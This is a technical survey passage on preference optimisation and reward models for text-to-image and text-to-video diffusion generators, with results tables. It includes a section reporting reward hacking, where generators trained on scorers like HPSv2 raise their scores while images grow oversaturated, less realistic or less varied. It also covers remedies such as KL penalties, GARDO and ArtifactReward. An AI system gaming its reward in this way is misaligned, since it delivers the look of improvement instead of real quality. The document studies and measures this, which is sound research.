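Kirstain and colleagues made the Pick-a-Pic images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL, so the pairs mostly record which faults in the images of 2023 generators people minded least. *SAIL* (2026) notes that the mismatch between the pairs and the generator's own images also grows during training, because the generator changes while the pairs stay the same. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compared fixed pairs with new ones made during training by the current version of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model, and DPO did better with the new pairs.

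The fresh pairs still need labels, though, and these usually come from another model. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) kept the Pick-a-Pic prompts, remade the images with newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and used several reward models to choose between them. This keeps the data current at a low cost, but it reintroduces reward models and their errors.

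Labels are also noisy, and Diffusion-DPO treats a near-tie like a clear win. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) generated four images per prompt and scored them with ImageReward. The generator improved faster and ended up better when trained on the pairs with the largest score differences than when trained on all pairs. Training on the pairs with the smallest differences improved it little. Because ImageReward supplied both the labels and the score differences, the experiment is better evidence about weak signals than about disagreement between people.

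Even a correct label doesn't show why an image won. A rater may prefer one image of a robot to another because the number 42 on its chest is legible, but Diffusion-DPO spreads the credit evenly over the background, the pose and every denoising step. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the places and steps where the reference model's errors on the two images differ most, and to areas linked to words in the prompt. In a blind study with SDXL, raters preferred its images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63% to 71% of comparisons.

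A more basic problem is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two gains. In the worked example, suppose the new generator's errors had risen to 0.122 on the preferred image and 0.115 on the rejected one. The generator would be worse at both images, with gains of −0.002 and −0.005, but the difference would still be 0.003 and the loss would still be 0.20.

Fu and colleagues found that this happens in real training. Both errors tended to rise as the gap widened, and with longer training the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture faults. Their remedy limits the push away from the rejected image, multiplying it by

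λ = (1 − μ) × ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

Here g_w and g_l are the vectors of the new generator's prediction errors on the winner and the loser, and μ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. The more closely the vectors align, the more a push away from the loser also damages the winner, and the smaller λ becomes. When they point in unrelated or opposite directions, λ stays at 1. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguarded version scored higher on PickScore than plain Diffusion-DPO for 66% of prompts. The gains on SDXL were smaller.

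### Real photographs in place of preference labels

The safeguard protects the preferred image, but that image may itself be poor. Chen and colleagues show preferred images from Pick-a-Pic with implausible details and unnatural colours. They therefore replaced the preferred images with professional photographs from HPDv3, the dataset used to train HPSv3.

Chen and colleagues started with 25,096 photographs and kept the 10,475 that were more colourful than average. For each one, software found the most eye-catching region, and an old version of Stable Diffusion repainted it, usually badly. The original became the winner and the repainted copy the loser, and the two differed only in that region. They then dropped the pairs with little visible damage and kept the 512 whose originals had the highest PickScore.

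Training has two stages. In the first, the generator learns to favour the photographs over its own current output, up to a set margin. The second applies the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss to the 512 pairs. The first stage matters because photographs are so unlike the generator's usual output that training on the pairs alone helped only slightly. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where DeQA is a score for image quality.

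| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | LAION score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 | 5.44 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 | 5.44 |
| Photographs, 512 pairs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 | 5.55 |

Diffusion-DPO with the old pairs lowered this newer generator's DeQA score, which fits the complaint about outdated data. The large gain in HPSv3 for the photographs is less impressive than it looks, because HPSv3 was trained on comparisons that include photographs from the same collection.

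Chen and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare pictures for 60 prompts, and they preferred the new method's pictures for most prompts. The new method also did well outside realistic styles, beating the original generator on 11 of 15 prompts for anime and 11 of 15 for concept art. It beat Diffusion-DPO on 9 of 15 prompts for anime and 10 of 15 for concept art, but with so few prompts, that lead could easily be chance.

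The method needs no new labels, but it still depends on human preferences through PickScore and the aesthetic filter that selected the HPDv3 photographs. The winning images may not need to be real photographs. When Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to popular AI-generated images from the sharing site Civitai, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher on all six automatic measures than it did with photographs. Most of those measures were trained on generated images and may favour their style, but the result still suggests that careful selection of the winners and the two-stage training explain much of the improvement.

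### Ranking a whole list

Pick-a-Pic has many images for most prompts, and splitting them into pairs loses information. If an image is preferred to eight others but loses to a ninth, training on that ninth pair still pushes the generator away from it. Wang and colleagues' method, LAIR, addresses this by using up to 30 images per prompt at once and accounting for how much they differ in quality.

They first scored every image with PickScore. For a list of N images with scores r₁ to r_N, each image gets the weight

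wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/τ) − 1/N

where τ controls how strongly the best image dominates. The weights add up to zero. With τ = 1, three images scoring 22, 21 and 20 get weights of about 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. If the second image scored 21.9 instead, the weights would be 0.16, 0.11 and −0.27. The order is the same, but training now favours the second image instead of pushing it down.

The loss for the list is

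loss = −Σ wᵢsᵢ + (λ/N) × Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the gain from Diffusion-DPO, the improvement in denoising image i over the reference model, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best gain for each image, sᵢ = N × wᵢ / (2λ). Each image therefore has a finite target, whereas the Diffusion-DPO loss keeps falling for as long as the gap between winner and loser grows.

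LAIR did better than Diffusion-DPO on all five automatic scorers, for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. On GenEval, which doesn't involve PickScore, LAIR raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42% to 51%, compared with 43% for Diffusion-DPO. It raised SDXL from 55% to 59%, although counting became slightly worse.

The lists seem to matter less than LAIR's name suggests. In a test on 100 prompts, lists of at most two images gave a PickScore of 21.89, and lists of up to 30 gave 21.95. On a larger set of prompts, a version trained only on which image in each list was best achieved about 92% of the full method's gain in PickScore. Much of LAIR's advantage over Diffusion-DPO probably comes from PickScore's cleaner labels and the finite targets.

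### When a separate reward model is still needed

LAIR depends on a reward model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a badly aligned one would produce a badly aligned generator. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* recommends DPO when preferences are available but a reward model would be unreliable or expensive. It also cites theoretical work suggesting that a reward model needs less data when learning to judge outputs is easier than learning to generate them. That is plausible for a request such as five apples on a table, where an object detector can check the count but few existing preference pairs will teach counting.

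A separate scorer is also needed for filtering training data and for best-of-N selection. A generator trained with Diffusion-DPO contains an implicit reward, but estimating it for one picture requires adding noise many times and running both the new generator and the reference model each time. PickScore requires only a single pass through a much smaller network. Developers who want to keep training on the generator's latest pictures need either a scorer or a steady supply of human raters.

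## Reward hacking: when scores rise and images get worse

The longer a generator trains on a scorer's output, the more the scorer's mistakes matter. In January 2026, Hong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, trained one generator on several different rewards and compared the damage. They used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, a generator from the Chinese company DeepSeek that builds an image piece by piece. Each run was planned for three passes through the prompts, about 3,000 steps, with one of these rewards:

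- HPSv2, for general appeal
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together
- the mixture from an earlier system called T2I-R1, which combines all three with a model that answers questions about images

### What each reward did to the pictures

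Training on HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and strong, unrealistic colours. The HPSv2 and aesthetic scores rose while the scores for depicting the requested objects correctly fell, and the measurements collapsed soon after step 1,200. Grounding DINO and ORM had the opposite effect, producing simple scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism.

Prompt-match rewards cause similar problems in flow models. *GDRO* (2026) shows that training with Flow-GRPO for readable text makes the lettering bigger, bolder and straighter until other parts of the picture disappear. Training on GenEval tends to produce flat drawings on plain backgrounds.

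Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO gave steadier but smaller gains, and the pictures were still oversaturated. Every reward setting also produced visible artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether scorers penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one faulty picture for the same prompt. HPSv2 scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, close to chance, and the LAION predictor did so in only 42%. Grounding DINO tied on 143 pairs and ORM on 149, since a deformed object can still match the prompt. ImageReward did best of the existing scorers, with 68%, perhaps because its raters had to judge whether things were depicted correctly.

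This helps explain why mixing rewards has limited benefits. Averaging reduces errors that differ between scorers, but no weighting will discourage a fault that none of them penalises.

### Adding a reward for clean images

Hong and colleagues filled this gap with ArtifactReward, which needs no new network. A ready-made vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers yes or no to a question about whether the picture contains artifacts, and the score is

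score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

They tuned only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images. The software repeatedly collected images that were misjudged under the current wording, had a language model explain the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the best versions. An example of the final wording mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate styles. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of the pairs. The same team chose the pairs and the tuning images, so this figure may overstate its accuracy.

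They then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter generator on WISE, a test in which GPT-4o rates the pictures.

| Training reward | Fit to prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
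| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 mixture | 0.466 | 0.593 | 0.673 |
| T2I-R1 mixture + ArtifactReward | 0.495 | 0.645 | 0.600 |

Training with HPSv2 alone is a clear case of reward hacking, because the images became prettier but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt than before training. With ArtifactReward, realism rose above its level before training, but the images lost some aesthetic quality.

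By contrast, training the smaller generator on HPSv2 improved all three ratings, with realism rising from 0.355 to 0.452. A weak generator probably has more room for real improvement before the scorer's errors outweigh the gains. ArtifactReward is also a learned score, so a long enough run could presumably produce flawed images that it rates highly too.

### Why training finds the scorer's errors

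A reward model learns from comparisons between ordinary outputs. Suppose its raters saw pictures with colour saturation between 30 and 60 out of 100, and usually preferred the more colourful picture in each pair. The model learns that more colour is better. No comparison included a picture at 90, so the data do not determine the score there. If the score keeps rising with saturation, training will move the generator towards 90, even if people would find the result garish. The model's test accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the test pictures come from the same range as the training pictures.

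He, Ye and colleagues (2025) give this account of reward hacking in *GARDO*. They add that rule-based rewards have a different weakness, because they measure one attribute and ignore the rest of the picture.

Selecting for high scores favours overrated images, even among familiar ones. Suppose each score is the image's true quality plus a random error, and quality and error follow bell curves of the same width. An image that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in quality, and the other point is error. If the errors spread three times as widely as quality, which is plausible for unfamiliar images, the average gain in quality is only 0.2 points.

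Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, tracked reward hacking in a one-step version of FLUX. Using prompts for animals, they left the generator unchanged and adjusted an image's starting noise over 500 rounds to raise its LAION aesthetic score. Without regularization, the aesthetic score climbed while two held-out rewards, HPSv2 and ImageReward, steadily fell, and the pictures developed cartoon-like faults. Since nobody retrained the generator, the decline must have come from pushing hard on the score rather than from a defect in a reinforcement learning algorithm.

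### Good pictures that look alike

A generator can also lose variety while each picture remains good. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this after training FLUX on HPSv2.1 with Flow-GRPO. The training score rose from 0.310 to 0.367. Scores on ImageReward and on Q-Align, a measure of image quality, also rose slightly. But the generator's coverage of artistic styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044.

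One test measured coverage by generating pictures in 27 styles and finding the WikiArt painting closest in style to each. The score is the estimated share of the collection that such matches would eventually reach, divided by the same estimate for real paintings. A generator that makes everything in one style scores low because it keeps matching the same few works. Faces also became more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.280 to 0.391, although the prompts specified different ages, ethnicities and features.

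Twenty evaluators chose which of five generators best reflected the requested variety. For lighting and colour, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7%.

This test partly measures prompt-following, because the prompts ask for different things. He et al. isolated variety better by comparing pictures made for the same prompt. After GenEval training without a KL penalty, their variety measure fell from 21.8 to 15.6. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising pictures for HPS or ImageReward made diverse subjects converge on White ones.

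Chen and colleagues based their remedy on the observation that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers HPSv2.1's score for a glossy picture. They learn a similar correction as a shift in the prompt's embedding, then train the generator on the corrected score. Style coverage rose to 0.253, above the original generator's, and the HPSv2.1 score still reached 0.343. However, they trained the generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for Flow-GRPO. SRPO, another method trained for 20 steps, also increased coverage, to 0.234. Steps in different algorithms are not equivalent, but short training may explain part of the benefit.

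The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes another approach, DDRL, which adds a penalty averaged over real images. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one therefore still applies to a style that the generator has stopped producing.

### What the remedies cost

Early stopping needs no extra computation, but it gives up any later improvement, and someone has to notice when to stop. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that early damage is slight and that average scores can hide it. A single stopping point also has to work for every prompt, including those whose images get worse early.

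The main drawback of the KL penalty is slower training. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps with different restraints. They used HPSv3 as a held-out reward and measured variety among images generated from the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
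| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The KL penalty protected quality and variety, but the generator learned the task more slowly. That run also skipped the division by the group's standard deviation, which made little difference by itself. *Flow-GRPO* had found that longer training with the penalty reaches about the same reward. With a fixed amount of training, however, the penalty can limit new skills. After training on one to nine objects, the generator drew ten objects correctly 28% of the time without a penalty and 9% with a strong one. *iADD* (2026) also found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking but gave a worse balance of reward and variety than its own method without one.

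GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures that the training reward ranks suspiciously high. To find them, it ranks each picture in a batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. GARDO also updates the reference model during training and gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. The HPSv3 score still ended below its starting value, so some hacking probably remained.

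Using an ensemble as a warning of reward hacking seems better than adding all its scores to the reward. When He and colleagues put the same two scorers directly into the reward for a text-rendering task, the generator took much longer to learn to write accurately. Combining scores also has mixed effects on variety. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding CLIP to HPSv2.1 raised Flow-GRPO's style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133 but lowered DanceGRPO's from 0.130 to 0.108.

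Hwang and colleagues' remedy applies to optimising single images. A generator is designed to start from noise that looks random, but optimising the score introduces patterns into that noise. Their penalty therefore keeps the average of the noise values near 0 and the average of their squares near 1. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 would meet both conditions, so they also split the noise into waves, from coarse to fine, and penalise an uneven spread of energy among them. This gave the highest aesthetic score and the highest held-out scores of the methods they compared. On one graphics processor, 100 rounds take about 2 minutes and a full run takes about 10. That may be acceptable for one important picture, but each new picture needs its own run. A low penalty also doesn't guarantee that the noise is random.

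The multi-reward method that Ba and colleagues published in May 2026 gives each prompt its own target. The original generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, first makes 50 pictures per prompt, and four reward models score them. The method keeps a picture unless another scores at least as well on all four models and higher on at least one. Training then moves the scores of new pictures towards those of the kept pictures.

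Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares sample pictures with examples of the damage each reward model tends to cause. If it finds similar damage, the system drops that reward model and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The system dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. The two remaining reward models, ICT and HP, had predicted human choices with 88% accuracy, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. After that, training could aim for better pictures than the original 50.

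Ba and colleagues argue that reward hacking comes from using one target for all prompts. Their proof concerns a loss that subtracts the reward from a constant, but the constant does not affect the direction of training. The more likely benefit is that their method's targets are finite, so training can stop when it reaches them.

Preparing the targets took 2 hours, about 12% of the total training time, and each step took 3% longer. The GPT-4o checks cost 1.5 cents each. Developers also have to let some runs fail first to get examples of each scorer's typical damage. In a study with ten annotators, the new method beat the original generator 76% of the time and a weighted mixture of the four rewards 80% of the time. It beat a generator trained on HP alone only 61% of the time, so choosing a better scorer may account for much of the improvement.

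### Can a held-out reward confirm a gain?

A drop in a held-out reward model's score is a useful warning, as Hwang and colleagues' curves show, but a rise is much weaker evidence that the images are improving. It is weaker still if the held-out model was trained on comparisons similar to those behind the reward being optimized. In Chen and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run, ImageReward rose while a separate aesthetic score fell from 6.42 to 5.89 and GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.517, so a developer who checked only ImageReward would have missed both declines.

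*Guidance Matters* (2026) produced misleading score gains without training. It increased the strength of classifier-free guidance in Stable Diffusion XL, which eventually causes oversaturated colours and artifacts. For an astronaut riding a horse, the HPSv2 score rose from 31.5 to 32.6 as the guidance setting went from 5.5 to 20. ImageReward and CLIP scores also rose over this range, while PickScore and LAION predictor scores did not. The researchers then designed a guidance method that raised common preference scores without producing better pictures than ordinary guidance.

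Some biases are common to almost all preference models. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 100 face photographs to vary 40 attributes separately. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of PickScore (0.64), MPS (0.49), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30). A generator that learned from PickScore to make prettier faces would therefore probably score higher on HPSv3 too, even if its pictures were otherwise no better.

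New human votes might not expose this bias toward attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real faces they found more attractive above the other real faces, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. To find out whether training has merely made faces prettier, a developer has to measure attractiveness separately before and after training.

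## VideoReward and RewardDance: scoring and steering video

A reward model for video has to judge how things move as well as everything an image scorer judges. People notice when a dancer's face changes halfway through a clip, a cup slides through a table, or a racing car hardly moves, and no single frame shows these faults. Finding them also takes more computation, because even a five-second clip has around a hundred frames, and the generator normally has to finish all of them before a scorer can rate any.

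Averaging an image model's scores across frames, an obvious shortcut for scoring video, ignores frame order, so shuffling a clip's frames or playing them backwards doesn't change its score. The average also can't exceed the score of the best frame. A generator can reach that maximum by repeating its best frame throughout the clip, so this reward favours a still picture.

Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, tried a version that needs even less computation. They retrained Wan2.1, an open video generator from Alibaba, to raise the PickScore of the first frame alone. An automatic score for human anatomy rose from 74.4 to 84.9, but a measure of whether the subject stays the same throughout the clip fell from 97.3 to 92.3 on their own prompts, the lowest of the five versions they compared. They used one frame because the graphics processor ran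 out of memory when they backpropagated through all 81 frames. PickScore also wasn't trained to judge motion, so the test doesn't show how well a better frame-based reward would do.

### What VideoReward learned from

Liu and colleagues, whose video study compared marks from 1 to 5 with paired judgements, also built a reward model called VideoReward. They wanted it to reflect what people think of current generators. Existing datasets mostly contained short, low-resolution clips, and a scorer trained on those may penalise glitches that newer models rarely make while missing subtler ones.

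They collected 16,000 prompts and had 12 generators turn them into 108,000 clips of three to six seconds. Six of the generators dated from between June 2023 and January 2024, and the other six from March to September 2024. The newer six supplied about 82% of the clips in the comparisons. Professional annotators then judged about 182,000 triplets, each made up of a prompt and two clips. They gave separate verdicts on three things:

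- visual quality, meaning everything they could judge from a still, such as sharpness and detail
- motion quality, including stability, natural movement and whether anything moves at all
- fit to the prompt, including the requested actions and camera movements

Three people judged each sample, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

The two clips in a triplet always came from different generators, so a scorer could learn partly to recognise the typical look of a good generator. That helps on a leaderboard but is less useful in training, where the scorer has to compare clips from the same generator.

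### Ties and other design choices

In VideoReward's version of the Bradley–Terry rule, which allows for ties, the probabilities are:

P(a wins) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b) − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(a wins) − P(b wins)

A larger θ makes ties more likely, and Liu and colleagues set it to 5. Two clips with equal scores then tie 67% of the time, and each wins 17% of the time. If one clip scores 1 point higher, it wins 35% of the time, loses 7% and ties 58%. With a lead of 3 points, it wins 80% of the time. Ties are most likely when the scores are equal, so training on a recorded tie pulls the two scores together.

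VideoReward is based on a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters and receives two frames per second. Liu and colleagues found that a constant interval between frames was better for judging motion than a constant number of frames per clip. With a constant number, the gaps grow with the length of the clip, so the same walk would look faster in a longer clip. The model can still miss a brief flicker that falls between frames.

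VideoReward also changes where the model produces each score. The visual and motion scores come after the video but before the prompt. Because the model processes its input in order, and each position can use only what came before it, the prompt can't affect those two scores. The score for prompt match comes after both the video and the prompt.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on VideoGen-RewardBench, a test that the team built from 26,457 pairs of clips.

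| Version | Overall, ties left out | Visual quality, ties included | Motion quality, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on marks from 1 to 5 | 70.2 | 54.2 | 61.2 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry rule | 72.6 | 52.3 | 59.4 |
| Rule with ties | 73.4 | 60.5 | 64.6 |
| Rule with ties, separate positions | 73.6 | 59.7 | 66.0 |

Modelling ties helped most where the test included ties. Separating the positions barely changed overall accuracy, but it removed an error that the benchmark hardly measures.

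On the same test, the video version of VisionReward reached 67.6%. VideoScore, an earlier model trained on ratings of older clips, got 50.2%, no better than guessing. But on a benchmark of two-second clips, mostly from older generators, VideoScore reached 71.7%, close to VideoReward's 72.9%. A video reward model can evidently become outdated within about a year.

VideoReward had some advantage on its own benchmark because the same team wrote the annotation guidelines for both the training and test data. But it also did well on another group's data. Mi and colleagues had annotators label the motion in generated portrait clips and removed the borderline cases. VideoReward's motion score separated acceptable from unacceptable clips with 79% accuracy.

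### Flow-DPO and Flow-RWR

Liu and colleagues then tried three ways of steering an internal video generator with 1 billion parameters. For the two that involve retraining, they used VideoReward to relabel the training pairs, weighting its three scores equally.

Flow-DPO applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to errors in the predicted velocity. When the input is a fraction t image and 1 − t noise, the squared error in the predicted noise equals t² times the squared error in the velocity. Converting the loss exactly from noise to velocity therefore replaces the penalty strength β with βt². At t = 0.1, the penalty strength is only 1% of β, so almost nothing keeps the generator close to the reference model in the noisiest steps. Liu and colleagues used a constant β instead.

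Flow-RWR, short for reward-weighted regression, keeps the ordinary training method but gives better clips more weight:

loss = exp(r) × (predicted velocity − true velocity)²

A clip with a reward of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a reward of 0, and a clip with a reward of −1 counts 0.37 times as much. The generator therefore still learns to imitate even a bad clip, whereas Flow-DPO pushes it away from that clip.

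The first three columns of the table show the percentage of comparisons in which VideoReward scored the retrained generator's clip higher than the original's. The last column shows the total score on VBench, a standard set of automatic tests for video generators.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.19 |
| Fine-tuning on winning clips | 61.3 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 82.31 |
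| Flow-RWR | 59.1 | 69.7 | 48.4 | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO, penalty βt² | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 83.41 |

With the exact conversion, Flow-DPO produced clips that VideoReward rated highly for beauty and smoothness but that often didn't match the prompt. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, and the fall in the VBench score supports that interpretation.

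The large win rates for the constant version are weak evidence, because VideoReward both labeled the training data and scored the results. The VBench score rose by only 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues also had people compare the results with the original generator's, using two annotators per sample and a third to settle disagreements, and report that this confirmed the improvement.

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* reports that training with Flow-DPO for too long badly damaged the videos, so the researchers trained only small added matrices and left the original weights unchanged. The paper also warns that VideoReward can keep giving high scores to clips that people find much worse.

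### Flow-NRG: guiding a noisy clip

Flow-NRG, short for noisy reward guidance, is a form of reward guidance that corrects the generator's velocity at each step:

guided velocity = velocity + w × (1 − t)/t × gradient of the reward

The weight w sets the strength of the guidance. The factor (1 − t)/t is 9 at t = 0.1, 1 at t = 0.5 and 0.11 at t = 0.9, so guidance is strongest while the clip is still mostly noise, and the reward model must be able to score very noisy clips. The software skips the correction at t = 0, where the factor would be infinite.

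Liu and colleagues trained a small scorer for this purpose from the generator's early layers. They added the same noise to both clips in each pair and assumed the preference stayed the same. When they guided clips for motion alone, the guided clips beat unguided ones 74.6% of the time. With a scorer trained only on clean clips, guided clips won 38.6% of the time, so guidance made the motion worse. They also tried predicting the finished clip from each noisy stage and scoring that prediction, but this produced unusable videos.

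The user can set a weight for each quality before making a clip. With all the weight on prompt match, guided clips won 70.4% of comparisons on that quality but only 46.5% on motion. With the weight split equally between visual and motion quality, they won 86.4% on visual quality and 93.2% on motion, but only 26.7% on prompt match. With weights of 0.8 on prompt match and 0.1 on each of the others, they won more than 60% on all three. VideoReward scored these comparisons too.

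Flow-NRG avoids retraining but adds a gradient calculation to every step of generating each clip. Selecting among several unfinished outputs, as DRM does for images, requires only scores and no gradients.

### RewardDance: asking whether one output is better

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gives a vision-language model a prompt, a reference output and a new output, and asks whether the new one is better. The score is the probability that the model answers "yes". This method keeps the model's last stage, which predicts the next word, whereas most teams replace it with a new layer that outputs a number.

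To find a good reference, the generator makes several candidates for the prompt, and RewardDance compares them in pairs. Better references gave better results in one image experiment, where those from the top of a batch of 16 led to a final prompt-match score of 83.6 and those from the bottom led to 80.6. RewardDance also learned to give reasons by copying a larger model. During generator training it answers before explaining, so the software needs only the probability of the first word.

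Wu and colleagues tested reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the image generator Seedream 3.0 and the video generator Seedance 1.0 by backpropagating through the reward models, as in ReFL.

| Size of reward model | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out image pairs | 64.7% | 69.4% | 65.4% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy on image pairs from other datasets | 69.1% | 69.6% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 80.9% |
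| Seedream's prompt match (74.1 before) | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| Seedance's lead, video from text | 28% | 32% | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Seedance's lead, video from an image | 29% | 34% | 37% | 41% | 47% |

The lead is the share of comparisons in which people judged the retrained generator better, minus the share in which they judged it worse. A lead of 49% could mean that people judged 60% of the clips better, 29% about the same and 11% worse. The 1B model produced more than half of the 49% lead, and larger models increased it further.

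The reward model's size seems to have mattered more than the new scoring method. With an 8B reward model, switching from an ordinary score to the probability of "yes" raised Seedream's prompt match only from 80.7 to 81.0. Adding reference images raised it to 81.6, and training on explanations raised it to 83.6.

RewardDance can also steer Seedream without retraining. Several images are started from different noise, and only the most promising ones are continued. With the 26B model, this raised the prompt-match score from 74.1 to 80.5, compared with 84.8 for retraining. Here, Wu and colleagues used a lighter version of RewardDance that needs no reference image.

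Wu and colleagues also claim to have solved reward hacking, citing the spread of the scores during training. With small reward models, the scores soon bunched together, which they took as a sign that the generator had settled on one kind of high-scoring output. The scores stayed spread out with the 26B model.

This is some evidence against a loss of variety, but it doesn't test for reward hacking. If a reward model overrated garish clips by different amounts, the scores would vary just as much. The spread also depends on how confident each model tends to be, so it isn't directly comparable between models. A better test would have people rate clips from several points in the same training run and check whether their ratings kept rising with the score. The human comparisons in the table are more reassuring, because the generators trained with larger reward models did better with people too.

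### How ByteDance trained Seedance

*Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes three reward models for its video generator. The first, a vision-language model, scores how well the video matches the prompt and whether objects keep their structure. The second scores motion, both to reduce faults and to encourage larger, livelier movements. The third scores the beauty of selected key frames, which is less risky here because the second model scores motion.

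For each quality, annotators picked the best and worst of several clips, but only if the best clip was at least as good as the worst in every other respect. This rule excludes pairs in which one clip looks better because nothing in it moves. It also means the reward models get no examples of how much sharpness people would give up for better movement.

ByteDance trained the generator directly on the combined rewards and reports that this worked better than DPO or group-relative reinforcement learning. It then alternated for several rounds between training the generator and updating the reward models. It also applied the rewards to the refiner, a second network that turns a low-resolution clip into a sharp one.

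Wu and colleagues used RewardDance on the version of Seedance 1.0 that had not yet had preference training, and its videos averaged 1.66 out of 2 for how well they matched the prompt. Google's Veo 3.0 averaged 1.63. ByteDance ran this test itself on 300 prompts, so the lead is too small to mean much.

### The bias towards still footage

Fast movement gives a generator more chances to blur a face or bend an arm the wrong way. A clip with little movement may therefore look better, and a reward model can learn to prefer it. VideoReward's annotators had instructions to mark down static clips, but several other criteria in their guidelines, such as stability and clear edges, are easier to meet when little moves.

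Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *McSc*, found a strong negative correlation between movement and visual quality in preference data. They then measured the effect on the generator VideoCrafter2, using dynamic degree, the VBench score for the amount of movement. Training with VideoDPO, an earlier method, lowered dynamic degree from 42.5 to 32.6, while the total VBench score rose from 80.4 to 81.9.

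Their correction changes the weights in the DPO loss. A reward model first rates the movement of objects and of the camera in both clips:

winner's weight = 0.5 + sigmoid(winner's lead in object movement + winner's lead in camera movement)

loser's weight = 2 − winner's weight

If both clips move equally, both weights are 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. If the winner scores 1 point lower on both kinds of movement, its weight falls to 0.62 and the loser's rises to 1.38. The generator then learns less from the winner. But as written, the formula also pushes the generator harder away from the loser, which has more movement, and this seems to work against the purpose.

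Dynamic degree still ended at 43.3, slightly above the original generator, and the VBench total rose to 84.0. Correcting for object movement alone gave a dynamic degree of 40.6, and correcting for camera movement alone gave 38.7. In a human evaluation of 100 groups of videos, McSc also did better than VideoDPO on motion and overall. Some of that advantage may come from its labels, which came from McSc's own reward model. That model has 7 billion parameters and judges each quality separately before comparing the clips.

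More movement isn't always better. Someone who asks for a candle in a quiet room doesn't want the camera to swing around, but keeping the camera still doesn't raise the dynamic degree score.

### Scoring the compressed video

Turning the compressed clip, or latent, into frames is one of the main computational burdens of using a reward during training. *DOLLAR* (2024) avoided this step by training a small network to predict the scores of HPSv2 and other pixel-based models directly from latents. The network probably misses the same flaws that those models miss.

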